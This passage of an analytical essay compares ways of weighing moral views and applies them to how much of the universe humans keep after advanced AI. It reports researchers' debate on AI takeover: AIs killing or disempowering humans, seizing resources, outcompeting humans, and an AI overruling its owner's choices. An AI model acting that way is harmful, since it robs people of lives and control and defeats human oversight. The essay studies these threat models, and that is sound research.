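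Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views pair by pair. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above imply the same choices when only bad things are at stake, so it is natural to assume that a given amount of suffering is equally bad on both. The worst future scores −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the view bounded only above, so the unbounded view's numbers have to be multiplied by 10,000. The two bounded views imply the same choices between good futures, so the gap between extinction and the ceiling should be the same for both. Together, these steps make the best future worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others.

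To see how much the method matters, they compare two options:

- The *safety-focused* option gives a 90% chance of common-sense eutopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The *upside-focused* option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

Here, eutopia means the best feasible future and dystopia the worst. The values above give the following average scores, which are comparable only within a row. Extinction scores zero in every row.

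| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between worst and best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gap between worst and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pair-by-pair comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the risk of dystopia determines the result. On the view bounded only above, a 10% chance of dystopia, worth −10,000, lowers the expected value by 1,000, and nothing on the other views is large enough to offset that. The next two methods shrink that view's numbers by a factor of thousands, so the risk of dystopia no longer dominates. The pair-by-pair method doesn't change that view's numbers but enlarges those of the unbounded view, on which a 70% chance of the best future is worth far more than a 90% chance of common-sense eutopia.

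With equal variance, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the options almost level, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. That result depends on the prior. In one example, the prior gives the best future a 10% chance, common-sense eutopia 60%, and extinction nearly all the rest. If the worst future has a 1% chance, the upside-focused option wins by 0.78 to 0.68. If it has a 0.1% chance, the safety-focused option wins by 0.72 to 0.13. Oddly, lowering the prior probability of dystopia makes the option that risks it look worse. This is because a rarer worst future adds less to the variance of the view bounded only above, so equalising the variances gives that view more weight.

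### When the universe turns out to be larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods that fix a gap between extreme outcomes, because those gaps depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humans could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose a donor at the time was choosing between two hospitals and had fixed the value of the best possible future at 1 on every view. After the discovery, each life saved would have less than a billionth of its former value on the linear view, but about the same value as before on a view with a low ceiling. A discovery about distant galaxies would therefore lead the donor to ignore the linear view when choosing a hospital, which seems absurd.

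The objection is weaker for decisions about shares, because half of all the stars scores 0.5 on the linear view however many stars there are. But the same person has to choose between hospitals and judge treaties with AI, and to be consistent they must use one scale for both. If the donor holds the value of a life fixed instead, the discovery makes the linear view a billion times *more* important in decisions about shares. Even someone who thought the linear view very unlikely would then have to follow it.

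Equal variance avoids the problem only if the prior stays the same when astronomers make discoveries. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) recommends using a person's fundamental prior, meaning their probabilities before any evidence. That keeps the scale stable, but hardly anyone could say what probabilities they would have given to universes of different sizes before knowing any physics.

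They argue for equal variance from the principle of "equal say", that equally credible views should have equal influence. Other scales can easily violate this principle. Suppose someone is unsure whether total or average well-being matters. If a scale makes the stakes equal for both views in a world with one person, the total view determines almost every real decision, because billions of people multiply its stakes. The average view determines almost all of them if the stakes are instead made equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

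Equalising the gap between best and worst also fails their test. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a utilitarian view on which the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a view that forbids all lying. Equalising the gaps makes a lie as bad on the second view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. This would then imply that Sophie should not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the second view fell to one in 100 million.

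Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that equal variance follows from two natural definitions of influence, though other definitions lead to other methods. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on the project writes that the project failed in a certain sense, and that no method can respect unanimous preferences, prevent one view from dictating and be independent of irrelevant alternatives all at once. A more basic objection to equal say is that people owe fairness to one another, not to theories. If the linear view is right, the stakes are enormous, and shrinking them for balance would be a mistake.

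Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that the unbounded view should have more influence over choices between outcomes that are all better than extinction. They reason that the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on that view under both equal variance and pair-by-pair comparison. They acknowledge a counterargument based on early bargains like Tom and Eve's, in which the unbounded view has less influence here in exchange for more in larger universes.

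### A moral parliament

Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. A person imagines a *moral parliament*, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The delegates bargain and then vote. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, they act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Acting as if the vote were a lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise, and choosing the option with the most votes prevents an unpopular one from winning by luck. The method doesn't need a common unit of value, because a view's influence depends on how many delegates it has.

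Suppose half the delegates hold the linear view and half the bounded one, and they must choose between a guaranteed 1% of the stars and a coin flip for everything or extinction. The linear delegates prefer the coin flip, which they value at 0.5, to the guarantee, which they value at 0.01. The bounded delegates prefer the guarantee, at 0.99 to 0.5. If the vote were split, the imaginary lottery between these options would be worth 0.255 to the linear side and 0.745 to the bounded side. Both would do better with a guaranteed 30%, which is worth 0.30 to the linear side and nearly 1 to the bounded side. The parliament would therefore push for a treaty that guarantees a larger share, if the AI systems would agree to one.

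Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory. It selects the option that maximises

(gain on view 1)^p₁ × (gain on view 2)^p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the person's confidence in each view, and the gains are measured from what happens if the views can't agree. Multiplying one view's numbers by 1,000 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

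If failure to agree means extinction, the guaranteed 1% scores √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.10, and the coin flip scores 0.5. The smallest guaranteed share that matches the coin flip is then about 25%, compared with 50% on the linear view alone, 0.01% on the bounded view alone, and about 1% if one averages the two views with extinction at 0 and everything at 1.

But it is unclear what "failure to agree" means when the views belong to one person. If it means that each view gets its worst available option, the best choice under the formula is to toss a fair coin to decide between the guarantee and the gamble.

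The result also depends on whether the views negotiate over decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing extinction. One of her views puts most weight on the donation, and the other on not killing. If she considers the choices separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she follows each view on the choice to which it gives most weight, so she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction.

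If humanity lost a tenth of the stars, the bounded delegates would lose only about 0.001% of the possible value, so they would vote against the loss in return for a tiny concession from the linear delegates, such as support for slightly reducing the risk of extinction. A parliament that considered both issues together could therefore protect that tenth even if linear delegates were a small minority, while one that voted on the stars alone might give it up.

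Negotiating every decision at once would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the result. Voting on decisions separately can also produce cycles. With three equally credible views, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging on a suitable common scale is better than bargaining.

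### Testing a verdict

Since no method has clearly won, it helps to check whether the choice of method changes the answer.

1. Write down how much value each view loses if humanity loses the share in question. For the linear view and the bounded view above, losing 10% of the stars costs 10% and 0.001%. Losing 99% costs 99% and 1%.
2. Decide in advance how much loss would still count as success, for example anything no worse than a 20% risk of losing everything.
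3. Combine the views in several ways, and express each result as the risk of losing everything that would be equally bad.
4. Find how confident in the linear view a person would have to be for the verdict to change.

The table does this for someone who gives each view a 50% chance. It assumes that whoever takes the lost stars does nothing good or bad with them. In the equal variance row, the prior gives the same probability to shares of 0%, 1%, 50%, 90% and 100%. The prior in the next row leaves out 0%.

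| Method | Losing 10% | Losing 99% | Confidence in the linear view at which losing 99% is as bad as a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap between extinction and everything | 5% | 50% | 19% |
| Equal value for the first star | 10% | 99% | 0.002% |
| Equal variance | 5% | 49% | 20% |
| Equal variance, without extinction | 0.1% | 2% | 96% |
| Bargaining, with extinction if it fails | 5% | 90% | 5% |

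Losing 10% passes the 20% test under every method, however the person divides her confidence, because none of these methods can make a loss worse than it is on the linear view. She can therefore decide that case without choosing a method. If she would tolerate only a 1% risk, though, losing 10% would fail under every method except one.

Losing 99% passes only if someone unsure between the two views equalises their variance and leaves extinction out of the prior. Without extinction, the bounded view's values are all nearly the same, so equalising the variance magnifies the differences between them until the linear view has about a ninetieth of the bounded view's weight. Anyone who relies on this method should be able to explain why extinction doesn't belong in the comparison. If she instead assumes that the first star is equally valuable on both views, a 0.002% chance that the linear view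 is right is enough to make losing 99% a failure.

The test should also include a view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad, in case the new owners use their stars to cause suffering. Suppose the person puts a third of her confidence in this view, and there is a 1% chance that an AI would devote its whole share to suffering. If the AI holds 99% of the stars and the gap between extinction and the best future is equal on all views, that chance lowers the average by about 33 times the gap. If humans keep 90% and use it well, the good they do outweighs the suffering on this view, and the same 1% chance barely lowers the average.

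## Applying the test to possible AI outcomes

Judging whether an outcome counts as success for AI alignment requires both a value function and a threshold for success. People who say that a share is "enough" may have any of several thresholds in mind.

### Four pass marks

Under the proportional-share criterion, a future is a failure if humanity ends up with a smaller share of resources than it started with. This verdict depends on the starting share, so it cannot follow from a value function defined only over final outcomes. People might still accept the criterion if they think humanity is entitled to what it had. The criterion is also useful for judging the engineers who built humanity's AI systems, because they can succeed even if humanity started from a weak position.

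If value scales linearly with humanity's share of resources, an outcome passes the test only if humanity keeps nearly all of them. The exact threshold depends on how much loss a person will tolerate. Someone who would accept a loss as bad as a 10% chance of extinction can set it at 90%. A future in which humans keep half would then fail, however rich everybody is. People with other value functions can usually accept a lower threshold.

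Someone with satiable values could accept an absolute minimum, such as a hundred times today's resources for each person. If value is 1 − 1/c, where c is resources as a multiple of today's, that minimum provides 99% of the possible gain. An outcome fails this standard if it leads to extinction, poverty, or a population that grows until each person has too little. Someone with logarithmic values should reject the standard, because a hundredfold increase provides only a small part of the gain possible with the resources of other stars.

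The last standard adds secure control to the minimum. Humans must be able to decide how to use their resources, and no one else may have the power to take them away. This standard suits the same people as the plain minimum, provided they care about the whole future and not just the next few decades. If humans live in luxury only as long as AI systems allow it, they meet the minimum but not this one.

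None of these standards covers what the AI systems do with their own share. Anyone who thinks the badness of suffering has no limit needs to add the condition that these systems don't cause much of it.

### Four outcomes

The next table shows how much of the possible gain over today humans could get if they kept 90% of all resources, a guaranteed 1%, one galaxy, only the solar system, or whatever AI systems chose to spare, which might be a millionth or less. If output rises in proportion to energy use, the Sun could support an economy 10¹³ times today's, and 10²² similar stars could support one 10³⁵ times today's. The low-ceiling function is 1 − 1/c. With the high-ceiling function, getting halfway to the limit takes 10¹⁸ stars.

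| What humans keep | Linear | Logarithmic | High ceiling | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 94% | 99% | almost 100% |
| A millionth | 0.0001% | 83% | 1% | almost 100% |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻⁹% | 71% | 0.00005% | almost 100% |
| The solar system | 10⁻²⁰% | 37% | 10⁻¹⁶% | almost 100% |
| Earth and its sunlight | practically 0% | 10% | practically 0% | 99.98% |

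The two bounded views agree about keeping 1% of the resources but disagree completely about keeping a single galaxy. Saying that value levels off therefore doesn't settle whether one galaxy would be enough. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, even a millionth of the endowment is 20,000 galaxies.

The pass marks give the following verdicts if humans start with 99% and "nearly everything" means at least 90%.

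| Outcome | Starting share | Nearly everything | Minimum | Secure minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep 90% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless AIs with a tenth could win a war |
| Humans keep 1% for certain | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass, if they also decide how to use it |
| Humans keep the solar system or one galaxy | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass only if they can defend it or rely on their neighbours |
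| AIs spare a millionth or less | Fail | Fail | Pass, down to about the size of Earth | Fail, if the AIs can take it back |

The second row assumes that humans are certain to keep their 1% share. If they had an even chance of losing it, the share would be worth about half as much on either bounded view.

### Would AI systems spare anything?

The last row assumes that AI systems would leave humans some resources after taking over. Alignment researchers disagree about whether AI systems would do this, although most agree that doing so would take only a small share of the systems' resources.

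Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much an AI civilisation would lose by keeping humans alive in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI civilisation expanding at full speed would probably wreck the human habitat as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose well under a billionth of the civilisation's long-run resources. Ord's figures support this, since if three of 20 billion galaxies slip out of reach each year, a full year's delay loses about 1.5 parts in ten billion. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of the resources.

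These figures measure what the AI gives up, which can differ greatly from what humans get. A billionth of the reachable universe is 20 galaxies, but an AI that sacrificed a billionth of its resources by waiting for people to be safe would not give humans 20 galaxies. They might end up with one planet or some computers.

Nate Soares doubts that humans would get even this. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would use the biosphere for fuel and the Sun for power, and that either would be fatal to them. It would also have a reason to remove humans, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. There are far fewer horses now that cars have replaced them, and those that remain are alive because people like having them around. Humans would need an AI to like them in the same way, and Soares thinks that getting it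 to care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

A superintelligence might not spare Earth even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an analogy in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. The comparison is a little unfair, since one stranger among billions is easier for Arnault to overlook than humanity is for an AI that humans built.

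Paul Christiano replied to Soares that because sparing humans would take so few resources, an AI's motives would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If AI systems have preferences as varied as that, a very weak wish to keep humans alive could outweigh the resources gained by killing them. A very weak wish to be rid of humans would be decisive too. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, mainly because AI systems might be fighting humans or one another, and even a few days' delay would matter in a war.

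Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky answer this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI with a billion preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might also decide that nematodes, the most numerous animals, count as people, or hold humans to the moral views of the 2020s forever. Its other preferences would interfere too, much as people who like wild nature might still remove the parasites. They conclude that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, and that most near misses would be terrible.

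Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound stranger than it is. If people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would stop and try something else. But an AI would need to have learned that habit too. The evidence that it might is that humans have the habit and language models learn from human writing. However, one species is a small sample, and nobody has seen what happens to a language model's preferences when it becomes powerful enough to act on all of them. During their exchange, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep humans and warp them in some direction it preferred.

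Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%, because the AI might be impatient, be in a race with other AIs, or never get around to such a small priority, as often happens in large organisations. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover and expects half of all people to die. A commenter put the chance that the AI would care at all at no more than 10–15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back rather than wait for industry to kill them by accident. All of these are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort.

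### Survival with a sliver

Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, makes the more hopeful forecast but still considers the result a serious loss. AI systems would let humanity live, roughly as people would probably spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. Life could be excellent, because a superintelligence has no use for human labour and so no reason to exploit anyone. But humans would have a tiny part of the cosmic endowment and no way to get more.

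According to Nesov, that limits what people could become. A mind can do only so much computing with a given amount of matter, so humans who wanted to grow as capable as the ruling AIs would fall far short. It would also limit their lifespans. Long after the stars burn out, any civilisation will have to live on stored energy, and one with a millionth of the energy must run at a millionth of the size or end a million times sooner.

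How bad this is depends on whether people keep benefiting from more life and greater abilities. Even someone who cares only about people now alive would see an enormous loss if a billionth year can be as good as the fortieth, but almost none under the low-ceiling function. Someone who cares about rank would also object to living permanently beneath other minds, even in comfort.

Nesov forecasts, very roughly, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the endowment, a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of something worse, which leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. One commenter considered that outcome unstable, because humanity would die out if the AIs valued it slightly less and would share real power if they valued it slightly more. Nesov also doesn't promise that people alive today would survive disempowerment. A sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and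 later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives. A minimum standard therefore has to specify whose minimum it is, since rebuilt humans might satisfy someone who wants the species to continue but not someone who wants her children to live.

Nesov sees the size of the loss as a reason to wait. If building superintelligence within ten years would leave humanity a tiny share of the universe's resources, then waiting a thousand years to do it properly would be well worth it. At a loss of three galaxies a year, the delay would forfeit 3,000 galaxies, or 0.000015% of the total. On a linear view, the delay is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of keeping everything by only one in five million. People who prioritize those now alive would judge it differently, since waiting could deprive the living of medical advances that might save their lives.

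### Keeping the forecast apart from the value

Whether AI would kill everyone is easy to confuse with how good survival would be. Soares said in the discussion of his post that he hadn't thought much about whether humans might get a spare asteroid or a star, because this hardly matters next to securing the cosmic endowment. In their online supplement, he and Yudkowsky call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" for humanity to be left with so little, even if people lived happily. So they would still consider this outcome a failure even if they were proved wrong about extinction.

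A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If so, it would be misleading to warn them of near-certain death when the real danger is losing the galaxies. Soares disputed this, guessing that people would change their minds on reflection. No survey seems to have tested either claim.

The value function determines how much the forecast matters. Suppose a takeover is certain, and new evidence cuts the chance of extinction from 90% to 25%. If survival on Earth is nearly as good as the best possible future, expected value rises from about 0.10 to 0.75, where the best possible future is 1. On a linear view, it rises by less than a millionth, even if the survivors get a millionth of the universe. Greenblatt says that moving between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction shouldn't change most people's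 actions much, which is right for anyone with linear values. But if extinction were the only harm, someone with satiable values would think a takeover nine times worse at 90% than at 10%, and should make correspondingly greater sacrifices to prevent one.

Even on a low-ceiling view, the expected loss from a takeover with a 25% chance of extinction could be more than a quarter of what matters. Greenblatt expects half of the people now alive to die in a takeover, and someone who cares about those people will count every death as a loss, whether or not the species recovers.

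### Would a starting share last?

The outcomes discussed so far are final shares of resources. Humans could start with 99% of the world's resources and still end up with much less, even without a war. In a simple case from Christiano, AI systems hold 1% and spend all of it on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend a tenth of their 99% that way and consume the rest. The AIs then spend 1 unit and humans 9.9, so the AIs end up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9%.

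In general, if AIs start with a share a and invest all of it, while humans invest a fraction f of theirs, the AIs finish with

a / [a + f(1 − a)]

The table shows the AIs' final share of influence.

| AIs' starting share | Humans invest half | Humans invest a tenth | Humans invest a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Christiano was not very worried about this. He suggested looking only at people's long-term preferences. Patient AIs then make a one-time gain because impatient humans drop out of the contest, and the remaining humans can compete on equal terms. He added that a majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers, and that most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources.

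Wei Dai thought this too quick, because people might conclude after long reflection that they should have cared about the distant future all along. Their present impatience would then be a mistake, and even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. If value is linear, a fall from 99% to 91% is as bad as eight percentage points of extinction risk, and humans who invest only a hundredth lose half of everything. On either bounded view in the tables above, the fall to 91% hardly matters.

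If some humans reinvest everything, as the AIs do, the loss happens only once. Suppose instead that all humans consume 90% of their returns and reinvest the rest. Their resources grow by 10% each round, while the AIs double theirs by reinvesting all their returns. AIs that start with 1% of all resources then overtake humanity in the eighth round.

In reply to Dai, Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long-term future and that AI could give them new ways to ruin it. He was particularly concerned that they would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. But he expected a well-aligned AI to understand that its owner wants influence she can use later, and to seek that influence as skilfully as an unaligned AI would.

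Dai compared the owner's position to playing chess against a superhuman machine. The owner can see her opponent gaining better positions, but can't do anything about it unless she lets her own AI choose every move. An AI that defers to her may fall behind, but if it overrules her whenever she wants to spend, she no longer controls it. Christiano's answer is persuasive for owners who would approve of the saving once they understood it, but less persuasive for those who already understand it and prefer to consume.

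People may also give up control without consuming anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily give AIs more and more power, and with it a growing share of real resources, even if each AI does what its user wants. Threats could shift control faster. Christiano imagines a group with 1% of resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The holders of the other 99% can't make the same threat because they want the world to survive.

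### Can good values compete?

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more general worry that human values might themselves be a competitive handicap. He assumes that human workers will not be able to compete with AI. That need not matter if AI systems do the work and human values direct it, just as parents can hire a guard to protect their children.

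Carlsmith's main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips can follow the same plan until each decides what to build, so neither has an advantage. They could also agree not to waste galaxies racing each other. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and they would refuse any agreement to stop because they want to burn things.

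A 1% advantage in speed could be decisive if galaxies belong to whoever arrives first. Leaving aside the expansion of space, a fleet travelling at close to the speed of light takes about ten billion years to reach a galaxy ten billion light years away. Rivals who are 1% faster get there about 100 million years sooner. The advantage disappears if everyone can get equally close to the speed of light, or if a late arrival can drive out the first settlers. It also does humans much less harm if settlers can easily defend what they hold, because humans would keep the galaxies they reached.

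One commenter on the talk thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. For someone with linear values, that is as bad as a 20% chance of extinction, and solving alignment would not remove it, but someone who needs only the solar system is in danger only if defence fails.

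Other good qualities might also be disadvantages in competition. People who refuse to lie, who stop to reflect, or who must protect fragile bodies could lose to rivals without those burdens. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on this kind of competition, at least against locusts. But he also sees a real danger that anyone strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere and for ever could become a tyrant or halt all progress. He thinks a universe of locusts might have some value, since agents that build spaceships must be intelligent and might be conscious.

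Humanity could start with a large share of resources and still lose or waste it, which affects how to read the starting-share standard. If humanity allowed open competition, it might begin with 99% and slowly lose it to rivals whose only merit was speed. Preventing this might let humanity keep its 99%, but under a government that wasted it.

### Mistakes in claims that a share is enough

The claim that one per cent of the universe is more than anyone could want depends on an unstated value function. It may well be true of what people want for themselves, but it is false of what a total utilitarian wants for the universe. Asking whether a millionth would also be enough, then one galaxy, then Earth, helps expose the assumption. Someone who thinks value levels off with few resources can say yes each time, while someone who thinks it levels off much later has to say no at some point and should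 be able to say roughly where.

An average can hide how uncertain humanity's share is. "Humans will keep a tenth on average" could describe a guaranteed tenth or a one-in-ten chance of keeping everything. These are equally good on a linear view, but on a low-ceiling view the guarantee is worth almost ten times as much. The symmetry argument behind the proportional-share criterion has the same problem, because under it a majority gets its share only on average, and a majority with an average share of 99% could still have a 1% chance of losing everything.

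People also confuse controlling resources with using them well. A comfortable life under AI rule doesn't show that humans control anything, and even if they do control resources, they may not achieve much with them. If humanity owned 18 billion galaxies but never left the solar system, it would meet the 90% standard. On a linear view, though, it would achieve no more than if it had kept only the solar system.
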